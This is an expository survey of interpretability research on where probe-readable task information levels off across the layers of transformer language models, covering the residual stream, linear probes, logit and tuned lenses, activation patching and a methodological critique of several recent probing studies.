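# Where reasoning information levels off across the layers of language models, and what the deeper layers do

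## How information moves through layers, and what saturation means

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it uses the vector at the final position to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers, and most large models today follow the same basic design.

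Researchers can record the vectors between layers and train a small classifier on them to test whether they encode some fact about the text, such as whether a statement is true or which way a player in a maze is about to turn. The accuracy of these classifiers often climbs through the early layers and then levels off, in many cases around the middle of the network. Researchers usually then say that the information has "saturated". The curve alone does not show that the model has finished the task at that depth and that the later layers only refine the result, though this may be roughly true for some tasks. Understanding why requires knowing how a transformer passes information from layer to layer and from word to word.

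### Layers and the residual stream

Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Writing $h_l$ for the hidden states that enter layer $l$, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the computation as follows:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

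$$m_l = \mathrm{FeedForward}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. In the last line, each block adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so the state near the top is the original token vector plus everything the blocks below have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

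The stream has limited space for information. A typical feed-forward block has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. They also saw hints that some components clear out old content, which is one reason to expect some information to become harder to find in late layers.

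For each position, attention scores that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of the hidden states at those positions. A mask excludes later positions. The feed-forward block works on each position separately (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*), so a token can draw on earlier tokens only through attention. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the hidden state at "in" holds little more than the word itself at the bottom of the stack. For the model to predict "Rome" there, attention in some layer has to bring in information from the position of "Colosseum". A model with no layers could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

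Layers near the top have less influence on later tokens partly because of the architecture, whatever the model has learned. Attention in each layer takes its input from the hidden states that enter that layer. In a 32-layer model, only layers 31 and 32 can therefore carry what layer 30 computes at the Colosseum's position to the word "in", and no layer can carry what layer 32 computes there. The last layer's output at a position is used only to predict the next token, so it can affect later text only through the token the model produces, which goes back into the first layer as new input.

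To compare models of different sizes, researchers use relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Some researchers number layers from zero and others from one, but this changes relative depth noticeably only in very shallow models.

Some recent models no longer fit the update equation exactly. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream with several parallel vectors per position and a learned matrix that mixes them from layer to layer. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such designs are used. When every block adds its output to one vector at equal weight, later additions count for relatively less, and later layers have difficulty recovering what an early layer wrote. Attention is still the only way information moves between positions. In these models,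 however, "the hidden state after layer 20" is a set of vectors, typically up to four, so a probing study has to specify which of them it used.

### Four ways of looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on hidden states to predict a label. For a hidden state $h$, it computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, not the language model. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method on image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. A probe tests whether a very simple model can recover the label from $h$. Good accuracy need not reflect anything the network has learned. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Hewitt and Liang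 (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that is still standard, which is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from the real one. They call the difference selectivity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that it tends to be high for linear probes and low for more powerful ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that low selectivity leaves open whether the probe found the property at all.

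The logit lens, which nostalgebraist described in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, applies the model's own output step to an intermediate hidden state: $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$, where $W_U$ converts a vector into one score per vocabulary token. It shows which next token the model would favour if it stopped at that layer or, in the more formal terms of *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), if all remaining layers contributed zero. The lens fails when the middle layers arrange information differently from the last one. In nostalgebraist's extreme example, a network that rotates its vectors at every layer could perform exactly the same computation as an ordinary one, but the lens would return nonsense. Milder mismatches occur in practice. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose and colleagues,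 2023) presents the tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer. On one passage, it gave interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the logit lens gave none. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, which gets its correction by averaging, over many texts, how a small change in an intermediate state alters the final states.

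Layer skipping means running the model without one layer's contribution and comparing the result with a normal run. To skip layer $s$, the experimenter sets $h_{s+1} = h_s$ and runs the remaining layers as usual. Csordás and colleagues measure how much each later layer's contribution and the output probabilities change. In a variant, they skip the layer only at positions up to a given token and measure changes only at the positions after it, which isolates the effect on later tokens. The method tests whether later computation depends on the layer but doesn't identify what the layer supplied.

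Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another input and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one runs "The Louvre is in", saves the internal states, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with one state swapped for its saved counterpart and compares the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". This shows whether that state carries the difference between the two prompts in a form that affects the answer. Patching a state from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to keep it. A null result can mislead because some models have backup components that take over when the usual one fails. In one case, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

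Curth and colleagues use patching to track a fact through the network. They change one family relation in a short story, then restore the original hidden state at a single position and layer. If restoring the state at the changed word brings back the original answer, at least some of that information has not yet reached the final position at that layer. If restoring the state at the final position brings back the original answer, the information has already reached it.

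### Present information and readable information

"Information saturates" sounds like a claim about a quantity that rises and then stops. The total quantity of information cannot rise at all. Let $H_l$ stand for the hidden states at all positions entering layer $l$, and let $Y$ be any label that depends on the text. Since the model computes $H_{l+1}$ from $H_l$ and nothing else, a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, gives

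$$I(Y; H_{l+1}) \le I(Y; H_l)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another to a reader with unlimited skill. Alain and Bengio put it in five words: "New information is never added." They illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion beside the same image file as a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain everything the photograph does, and nobody being stalked could use them in time.

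Two things can still grow with depth. One is the information at a single position. The inequality covers all positions together, so the state at "in" can still gain information that attention brings from the rest of the prompt. Most probes read only one position at a time, so part of any rise in their accuracy may come from information arriving from other positions. The choice of position can matter more than the choice of layer. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, had two models write out their reasoning while navigating grid mazes, and trained probes to predict the move each model would make if its reasoning stopped at a given token. At every layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, probes scored 0.12 to 0.16 higher at tokens where the Jacobian lens gave direction words a high probability than at random tokens. Accuracy barely changed across layers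 11 to 20.

In the strictest sense, even the hidden state at a single position contains nearly all the information in the prompt from the early layers on. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard transformers two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token with probability one, before and after training. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no identical states at any layer. They also rebuilt 20-token prompts without error from GPT-2 Small's hidden states at a single layer. So when a probe fails, it is hardly ever because the information is gone. But the differences between states can be very small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. Some of that increase is probably because the vectors get longer,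 but a classifier trained on limited examples can do little with differences of 0.001.

The other thing that can grow is how easily a simple probe can read the information. Suppose a story states whether a lamp was on at the start ($a = 1$ or $0$) and whether someone then pressed the switch ($b = 1$ or $0$), and the hidden state stores $a$ and $b$ along two separate directions. The label is 1 if the lamp is now on, which happens when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. No linear probe can get more than three of the four cases right. If a feed-forward block then adds the product $ab$ along a third direction, the sum $a + b - 2ab$ equals the label exactly, so a linear probe can get all four cases right. The product adds no information beyond $a$ and $b$, but it supplies a nonlinear term that the probe cannot compute.

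Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition called predictive V-information, which counts only the information that a specified family of readers can extract. It equals ordinary mutual information if the readers have no limits, but if they are limited, computation can create it, much as decrypting an intercepted message creates information for an officer who cannot break the code. Hewitt and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, also describe a language model's representations as constructing usable information about the text. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, reach a similar conclusion for a learner with finite data, which can gain from the hidden states of a model such as BERT even though they contain exactly the same information as the sentence.

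A curve of probe accuracy shows what one type of probe can extract at the chosen positions when trained on a given amount of data. The curve changes with the type of probe. On the maze task at layer 15, for example, Dimofte and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.800 and a small neural network scored 0.857. Where the curve is flat, the layers may still be making another label easier to extract, one for which nobody trained a probe.

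A probe can also recover information that has little or no effect on the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers split hidden states into recurring components, or features, and deleted groups of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the output up to 27% of the time. Deleting equally large groups that mattered only to the probe flipped it 6% of the time, compared with 1% for random groups. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this mismatch and its reverse in image models that count objects. Final-layer states at the objects' positions let a probe recover the count but had no effect on the answer. Middle-layer states at those positions did affect the answer, although the probe could recover the count from them only weakly.

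### Four meanings of saturation

Researchers use "saturation" and its near-synonyms for at least four findings, each with its own method.

| What levels off | Finding | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (probe plateau) | Probes on later layers predict the label no better | Linear probe |
| Top prediction (saturation event) | The most probable next token stops changing | Logit lens |
| Influence on later tokens | Disturbing a layer at earlier positions barely alters later ones | Layer skipping, activation patching |
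| Need for the layers | The model keeps most of its test score after their permanent removal | Layer pruning |

These sometimes happen at roughly the same depth, but they don't have to. At layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, well inside the probe plateau, Dimofte and colleagues also used the Jacobian lens as a classifier, taking whichever of the four moves it ranked highest. It scored 0.266, close to the 0.25 expected by chance, while the linear probe scored 0.80. At most points in written reasoning the next word is not a move, so a state can hold the move clearly without pushing the model to name it.

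The correct answer can also rank first at intermediate layers and then fall in rank by the last layer. Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens to Phi-4-Reasoning on family-relation stories that required a chain of ten relations. The correct relation ranked first in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers, but in only 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a fill-in-the-blank line. They suspect this happened because the prompt format differed from what the model's later training had prepared it for. Even so, a logit lens reading taken two-thirds of the way through the layers would have been a poor predictor of the model's output.

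A layer can have little influence on later tokens and still be necessary for the current prediction. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, computation at later positions hardly changed, apart from some special layers at the very top. The prediction at the current position suffered about as much as when they skipped early layers, so measuring only the effect on later positions would understate the damage from deleting those layers. The measured damage also depends on the test. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier pruning work by Gromov and colleagues that removed half of a model's layers with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, but with a loss in mathematics. To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a damaged model only has to rank the right option above the others, which is easier than completing a calculation without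 a mistake.

### Where a plateau begins: an example with eight layers

Even with a single definition of saturation, the depth at which it occurs depends on the rule we choose for locating it. Here are invented accuracies for a linear probe that predicts a yes-or-no label from each layer of an eight-layer model, where guessing gives 0.50.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
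| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

One reasonable rule picks the first layer that reaches 80% of the total gain over chance. The best accuracy is 0.87 and chance is 0.50, so the threshold is 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.796, which layer 4 is the first to pass. A rule of "within two points of the best" requires 0.85 and gives layer 5, while "first layer at the maximum" gives layer 6. Three papers could therefore use the same eight numbers and report that the information levels off at a relative depth of 0.50, 0.625 or 0.75.

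The rules also differ in how sensitive they are to noise. With 500 test examples, an accuracy of 0.87 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is more than the gap between layers 5 and 6. If a second run gave 0.88 at layer 7 and the same results everywhere else, "first layer at the maximum" would move to layer 7, a relative depth of 0.875, while the other two rules would give the same layers as before. None of the three rules accounts for the dip at layer 8, which could be noise or could mean that the last layer has begun to replace information about this label with information needed to predict the next token.

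Measured curves can be flatter than this one. The linear probes on GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.800 in layer 15 and peaked at 0.818 in layer 17, with little change between layers 11 and 20. The maze information levels off at layer 17 if that means reaching the peak, but at layer 15 or earlier if it means coming within 0.02 of the peak.

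## Probing studies of where task information levels off

The maze probes in GPT-OSS-20B were already near their best at layer 11 of 24, a relative depth of 0.46. Probes for other labels level off anywhere from a fifth of the way through the network to just below the top, and two labels can level off at very different depths within the same model. This spread comes partly from the tasks and partly from each study's choice of data, token position and rule for picking a layer.

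### Addition in four stages

Addition suits this kind of study because its intermediate quantities can be listed in advance. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, looked for them in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model that gets 97% of one- to six-digit additions right. Each prompt had the form "Calculate: num1+num2 = ", and the probes read the hidden state at the closing space, from which the model predicts the first token of the answer. Yan trained a separate linear classifier for each layer on 80% of the problems and tested it on the rest.

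A classifier could identify the form of the expression at an earlier layer than the other information Yan tested. It had to distinguish sums with the larger number first, sums with the smaller number first, and sums of a number with itself. Yan trained it on two-digit numbers, and by layer 14 it was nearly always right on four-digit numbers.

The probes detected carries and the total next. Accuracy for a carry in the units, tens or hundreds column began to climb around layer 14 and was close to 100% by layer 19. To test for the total, Yan gave the probe ten neighbouring totals to choose from, such as 500 to 509. Its accuracy stayed near chance up to layer 8, rose steeply around layer 16 and was close to 100% from layer 19 on.

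Probes for the separate digits of the total reached high accuracy only after about layer 28. Yan tracked the last stage, the answer itself, with the logit lens. In 1,000 problems with three-digit totals, the correct token first became the model's top prediction between layers 23 and 31. This happened most often at layer 30 (45% of problems), eleven layers after a probe could read the total. In the abstract of the published version, Yan reports that probe accuracy typically peaked at 95% and reached up to 99%.

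The order of the second and third stages is less certain than the rest. Totals from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so the probe for the total was in effect classifying the units digit within a narrow range. It succeeded nine layers before the probe for the units digit of any three-digit total. It also had about 4,000 training problems per range, compared with 1,000 for the digit probe. With equal data and equal ranges, the digits might have become readable much earlier.

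### Solvability, response modes and moral frameworks

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tested whether probes can detect from hidden states that a mathematical problem has no solution. They used 313 solvable problems, from school level to Olympiad level, and 1,102 unsolvable versions that lack a necessary fact or contain a contradiction. One unsolvable version asks for number plates whose two letters must be both different and the same. The models wrote out their attempts, and the probes read the hidden states at 20 tokens spaced evenly through each attempt.

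The study scores its probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random unsolvable problem above a random solvable one, so 0.5 is chance. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best layer was 16 of 32, with an AUC of 0.655. In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it was layer 18 of 36, with an AUC of 0.790, and a variant trained to reason at length reached 0.872 at the same layer. In most of the models, AUC stayed flat or fell slightly after the peak. The best layer in the larger Qwen3-30B was 36 of 48, three-quarters of the way through, so the peak is not always near the middle, even within one model family. In Llama, the probe ranks a pair correctly only about two times in three, so the information that levels off there predicts solvability only weakly.

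Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied mildly awkward requests, such as one for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, answered 58 of 100 such prompts and asked a clarifying question in response to the other 42. A probe predicted from the last token of the prompt whether the model would answer or ask. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. With 100 prompts, a score of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.036, so the variation within that range means little.

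In the same 70B model, a probe for a different label worked best at a much later layer. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) had models reason about moral dilemmas in four written steps. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step, for example 40 to duty-based ethics and 30 to utilitarianism. The probe predicted this division from the hidden state at the step's last token. Its error, measured by KL divergence (zero when the predicted division matches the real one), was lowest at layer 63 of 81 in the 70B Llama model (0.123) and at layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B (0.137).

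Huang and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why Llama peaks late and Qwen early, but the contrast looks weaker in their own curves. In Llama, 26 of the 81 layers come within 0.005 of the best error, and layer 50 comes within 0.001. In Qwen, 14 layers come within 0.005. Probe training also failed at 23 Qwen layers from layer 57 upward, where the error rose above 1 and in one case reached 11.77. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unstable optimisation and draw no conclusion from those layers. Qwen's early optimum is therefore the best of only 58 layers, which exclude most of the region where Llama's optimum lies.

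### Do harder concepts appear deeper?

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, had earlier proposed, as a general explanation for such differences, that harder concepts become readable in deeper layers. They trained linear probes on nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 18 to 40 layers, using nine sets of questions with two possible answers. Accuracy on statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" rose quickly to almost 100% and stayed there. Accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews rose early and levelled off in intermediate layers. Accuracy on StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated steps, did not reliably pass 70%. It peaked in the middle layers and then fell, as did accuracy on a task about tracking coin flips.

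The evidence for the rule is weaker than it appears from these curves, because the measure of difficulty is partly circular. Jin and colleagues ranked the question sets by how well three models answered them, but they also classed a set as easy when probes did well on it at early or middle layers. These criteria conflict for some sets. The study counts CommonClaim (common-knowledge statements) and the sarcasm set as easy, though the models answered 65% and 66% of them correctly, and counts StrategyQA and CounterFact (altered facts) as complex, though the models scored higher on them, at 70% and 71%. In addition, a curve that hardly rises levels off early however hard the task is.

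The printed formula for the levelling-off point also has a problem. It defines this "converging point" as the largest relative depth at which accuracy differs by less than 3% from the layer before, which is the last layer for any curve that is flat at the end. The study reports earlier points, so it must have calculated them another way. In a separate test on Gemma-2B, putting a meaningless string such as "aaa" in front of the question moved the curves to the right, towards deeper layers. The concept being tested was the same, so the levelling-off depth also depends on the input's wording.

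The order in which labels become readable across layers can depend on how a researcher prepares the data. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens probed four models for the category of a prompt, using 215 prompts in 16 categories. Logical reasoning and spatial navigation were among the categories that became readable early. This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues, since a model's layers can encode that a prompt is a logic puzzle long before any layer encodes the solution. But the category rankings from standardised and raw hidden states had a rank correlation of 0.287, where 1 would mean the same order. Rescaling every state to the same length lowered it to 0.101. Bouwens therefore claims only that categories fall into early, middle and late groups.

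*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., 2026) reports that the best layer for a probe varies with the question set used to train it. The probes read the last token of a proposed answer in Llama-3.1-8B and judged whether the answer was correct. Each probe was trained on one question set, and its score is an average over nine sets. Among the upper 16 layers, the best was layer 18 for probes trained on ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) or OpenBookQA (another science set), and layer 20 for those trained on ARC-Easy. Scores also varied between neighbouring layers. The OpenBookQA probe scored 0.635 at layer 21, 0.578 at layer 22 and 0.664 at layer 23. Given this variation, a two-layer gap between question sets is weak evidence that the model processes them differently.

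Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, used linear probes on the 40-layer Qwen3-14B to predict whether a question called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (abduction means finding the best explanation). Accuracy rose with depth and reached 100% at layer 32, but the meaning of this result is disputed.

| Relative depth | What the probe predicts | Model and layer | Why this layer | Score there | Study |
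|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Mix of ethical theories | Qwen2.5-72B, 17 of 81 | Lowest error | KL 0.137 | Huang and colleagues |
| 0.44 | Form of an addition | Llama-3-8B, 14 of 32 | Near ceiling | Nearly 100% | Yan |
| 0.45 | Answer or clarifying question | Llama-3.3-70B, 36 of 80 | Start of plateau | 0.83–0.87 | Jalal-Kamali |
| 0.50 | Solvability | Llama-3.1-8B, 16 of 32 | Best layer | AUC 0.655 | Xiros and colleagues |
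| 0.50 | Solvability | Qwen3-4B, 18 of 36 | Best layer | AUC 0.790 | Xiros and colleagues |
| 0.56 | Correct answer (trained on ARC-Challenge) | Llama-3.1-8B, 18 of 32 | Best of upper half | 0.719 | Damirchi and colleagues |
| 0.56 | Correct answer (trained on OpenBookQA) | Llama-3.1-8B, 18 of 32 | Best of upper half | 0.692 | Damirchi and colleagues |
| 0.59 | Carries and total | Llama-3-8B, 19 of 32 | Near ceiling | Nearly 100% | Yan |
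| 0.63 | Correct answer (trained on ARC-Easy) | Llama-3.1-8B, 20 of 32 | Best of upper half | 0.738 | Damirchi and colleagues |
| 0.75 | Solvability | Qwen3-30B, 36 of 48 | Best layer | AUC 0.824 | Xiros and colleagues |
| 0.78 | Mix of ethical theories | Llama-3.3-70B, 63 of 81 | Lowest error | KL 0.123 | Huang and colleagues |
| 0.80 | Type of reasoning | Qwen3-14B, 32 of 40 | First at 100% | 100% | Sahoo and colleagues |
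| 0.88 | Digits of the total | Llama-3-8B, 28 of 32 | Start of plateau | High | Yan |

Eight of the thirteen rows fall between 0.44 and 0.63, which fits the common impression that task information levels off around the middle. But three of those eight come from a search that began at the middle, so it could not have found an earlier peak. The rows also use different rules for choosing a layer. If we took the first Llama layer whose error on ethical theories is close to the lowest, that row would move from 0.78 to 0.62 or less.

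### When later layers only copy

Probe accuracy can stay flat across layers even if those layers do nothing, because whatever one layer writes to the residual stream stays there by default. Suppose layer 14 writes a yes-or-no label as +1 or −1 along some direction, and the rest of the stream adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 along that direction. A probe that reads the sign is right 97.7% of the time. If every later layer writes only along other directions, probes on those layers will also score 97.7%, although none of the layers has used or changed the label.

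The slight decline that often follows a peak can arise in the same way. If later layers add unrelated material along the label's direction, with another 0.5 of independent variation, the total standard deviation becomes 0.71 and accuracy falls to 92.1%. A trained probe can avoid some of this loss if it can estimate the new material from other directions and subtract it. In the addition results, accuracy on the hundreds carry peaked at layers 19 to 20, dropped noticeably and then recovered a little. Yan similarly suggests that the later layers may have begun to represent other quantities, which partly obscured the carry.

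One way to test whether later layers copy information or change it is to train a probe on layer 14 and apply it unchanged to layer 20. If the probe still works, the model has probably carried the feature forward as it was. If only a newly trained probe works, some layer has changed how the information is represented. Most published curves cannot show the difference because they use a new probe at every layer.

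Researchers can also probe what each layer adds, $h_{l+1} - h_l$, instead of the accumulated state. Features that a layer passes on unchanged largely drop out of this difference. Damirchi and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on these differences, taken over all tokens and layers, to recognise correct answers. After training on ARC-Challenge, the network averaged 79% on the eight other question sets, against 70% for a linear probe on the middle layer, which shows that the layers' updates carry usable information about correctness.

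It is less clear whether the differences are a better source than the raw states. When given raw states instead, the same network scored higher after training on ARC-Challenge (84%) and lower after training on OpenBookQA (70% against 77%). Much of the gain over the linear probe seems to come from using many tokens and layers at once. Because the network pools all the layers, its score can't be used to tell which layers were still adding information about the answer during the plateau.

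### Control labels, prompt-only baselines and new data

Before researchers ask what a layer contributes, they have to rule out that the probe would have done as well without the model's processing. One risk is overfitting. A hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so a linear classifier trained on 100 examples can fit any labels, even random ones. Hewitt and Liang guard against this with random control labels. Jalal-Kamali ran a related check, repeating the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. From layer 16 on, accuracy with the real labels was higher than in every shuffled run, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

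Shuffling shows that the hidden states are related to the labels, but not whether this is due to the model's own processing or the wording of the prompt. Any competent model tends to ask clarifying questions when a request is vague. To estimate the effect of wording, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had not produced any of the responses. That probe reached 0.72.

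The 70B model's probe clearly exceeds the small model's prompt-only baseline only after layer 20. At layer 20 it scored 0.74, barely above the small model's score, and it rose to 0.83–0.87 between layers 20 and 36. Jalal-Kamali notes that even this margin of up to 14 points cannot be attributed entirely to the response, because a larger model may also represent the same prompt in more detail.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) probed five models for judgments about people's conduct, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had an obligation. Averaged over models, labels and layers, balanced accuracy was 73.8% at the last token of the prompt and 71.1% at the point where the model gave its verdict, after its written reasoning. Accuracy at both positions generally peaked in the middle or later layers. Since the labels could already be read from the model's activations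 at the end of the prompt, the later probe's success is not evidence that the reasoning produced them. Probes for answers during a chain of thought have the same limitation.

In the study of ethical theories, Huang and colleagues probed the hidden state that follows the text GPT-OSS-120B scored, so a probe might succeed by detecting words such as "duty" or "harm" that the probed model had just written. Their probes had 17% to 22% less error than a baseline based only on which of the four steps it was. This shows that the probes use more than the step number, but comparing them with a simple classifier that uses the words of the step would be a fairer test of the model's processing.

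The prompts may also have inflated the solvability probes' scores. Xiros and colleagues pooled hidden states from several prompt wordings. In one wording, used only on unsolvable problems, they told the model that the problem was probably unsolvable because of a contradiction or missing information. If the pool included those cases, a probe could have scored higher by detecting the wording. A prompt-only baseline, or training on the neutral wording alone, would show how much this affected the scores.

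Neither Yan nor Jin and colleagues report results for shuffled labels or a prompt-only baseline. In the addition study, the near-chance scores for the total in layers 0 to 8 partly substitute for these controls. They show that the total was not readily available at the probed position in those layers, so later layers had to compute it or bring it in from other positions.

A probe can also learn a shortcut that works only on its own data set, which tests on new data can reveal. All the probes in the table were tested on examples they had not seen in training, but new examples from the same source often contain the same shortcuts. Yan's transfer from two-digit to four-digit numbers is a harder test. Yan also applied a probe for the hundreds digit of a sum to other operations, but gives two versions of the result. In one, accuracy peaks above 0.8 on multiplication and at 0.6 to 0.7 on subtraction.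 In the other, accuracy approaches 0.9 on both and is higher on subtraction.

Damirchi and colleagues ran the strictest test of this kind by training probes on one question set and testing them on others. A probe trained on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, scored 84% on BoolQ and averaged 51% on the eight other sets. One trained on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, fell from 89% to 63%. The ARC-Challenge probe fell only from 75% to 70%. A plateau measured on a single question set may therefore reflect where features of that set become readable, and a different set could give a different curve for nominally the same label.

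### Task format in place of reasoning

The 100% accuracy in identifying types of reasoning is the clearest case of such a shortcut. Sahoo and colleagues used 250 questions for each type and took all the deductive questions from LogiQA, the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge and the abductive ones from αNLI. A probe can therefore label every deductive question correctly by detecting LogiQA's style, without any information about deduction. A probe trained to identify the data set also scored 100%. The probe was still almost perfect when αNLI was left out so that every question had four options, so the number of options was not the only clue.

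To remove format from the hidden states, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each state from the question's source, its number of options and the length of the response, then subtracted the prediction. The probe scored about 33.5% on what remained, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format entirely explains the separation.

This test can't support such a strong conclusion. Source and reasoning type correspond one to one in this data, so subtracting everything that the source predicts removes every average difference between the types. The probe would therefore have fallen to chance whether or not any of those differences came from reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the method may remove genuine signal and leave a version without the source label to later work.

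They offer two other pieces of evidence. Pushing hidden states toward another reasoning type corrected 40% of wrong answers, compared with 32% for pushes in random directions, a difference well within chance (p = 0.286). That experiment had at most 15 questions, too few to detect a moderate effect. When they compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, it matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, a little above the 33.3% expected by chance. Perfect probe accuracy on this data isn't evidence that the model has separate modes of reasoning, though the experiments don't rule them out.

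A better design takes all classes from one source. The solvability study comes closer to this, because each unsolvable problem is an edited version of a solvable one. Jin and colleagues also avoid the data-set confound by training each probe within a single question set, though subtler word patterns could still raise a probe's accuracy. Bouwens's prompt categories are more open to confounding, because a spatial puzzle and a logic puzzle usually differ in vocabulary.

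### Readable information that the model does not use

Even when a probe passes all of these checks, only an intervention can test whether the model uses the information the probe reads. The response-mode study gives the strongest positive result. Jalal-Kamali computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts that drew a clarifying question. Adding this direction at high strength to the residual stream at layer 40, inside the plateau, raised the rate of clarifying questions on 50 test prompts from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered the rate to 0%. Removing the direction at all 80 layers reduced clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data swapped roles. Removing a random direction barely changed the rate.

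In other cases readable information fails this test. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small 10-layer transformers on a task with known intermediate steps, much like Yan's addition problems. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the model had to output the digit of $N$ at that position in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

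For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 16 and dropping the fraction gives 15, and the remainder when 15 is divided by 16 is also 15. The trained models were right on 99.8% of new combinations of number and base.

Linear probes, scored by $R^2$ (the share of variation the probe explains), found these quantities in an order that fits the formula. At the token that gives the digit position, $B^D$ was perfectly readable at layer 0, and $N/B^D$ was most readable at layer 2 ($R^2$ = 0.96). The answer was most readable at the output position in the last layer ($R^2$ = 0.94). A regression on $N$, $B$ and $D$ alone explained at most half of the variation in any of these quantities, so the probes beat this input-only baseline. A second baseline, untrained networks with random weights, gave more reason for doubt because some of the intermediate quantities were nearly as readable there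 as in the trained networks.

Darade and Thorat then tested whether the model passes the quotient $N/B^D$ from the digit-position token to the output positions. They replaced what the output positions read from that token with what they would have read in another problem. If the quotient travelled along this route, using another problem's $N$ should have changed the answer. Replacing $N$ or $B$ never changed the answer, but replacing $D$ produced the other problem's answer in 99.8% of cases. The output positions were reading only which digit to report, although many calculations were readable at that token. A further search suggested that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions by mostly separate routes and combine there late.

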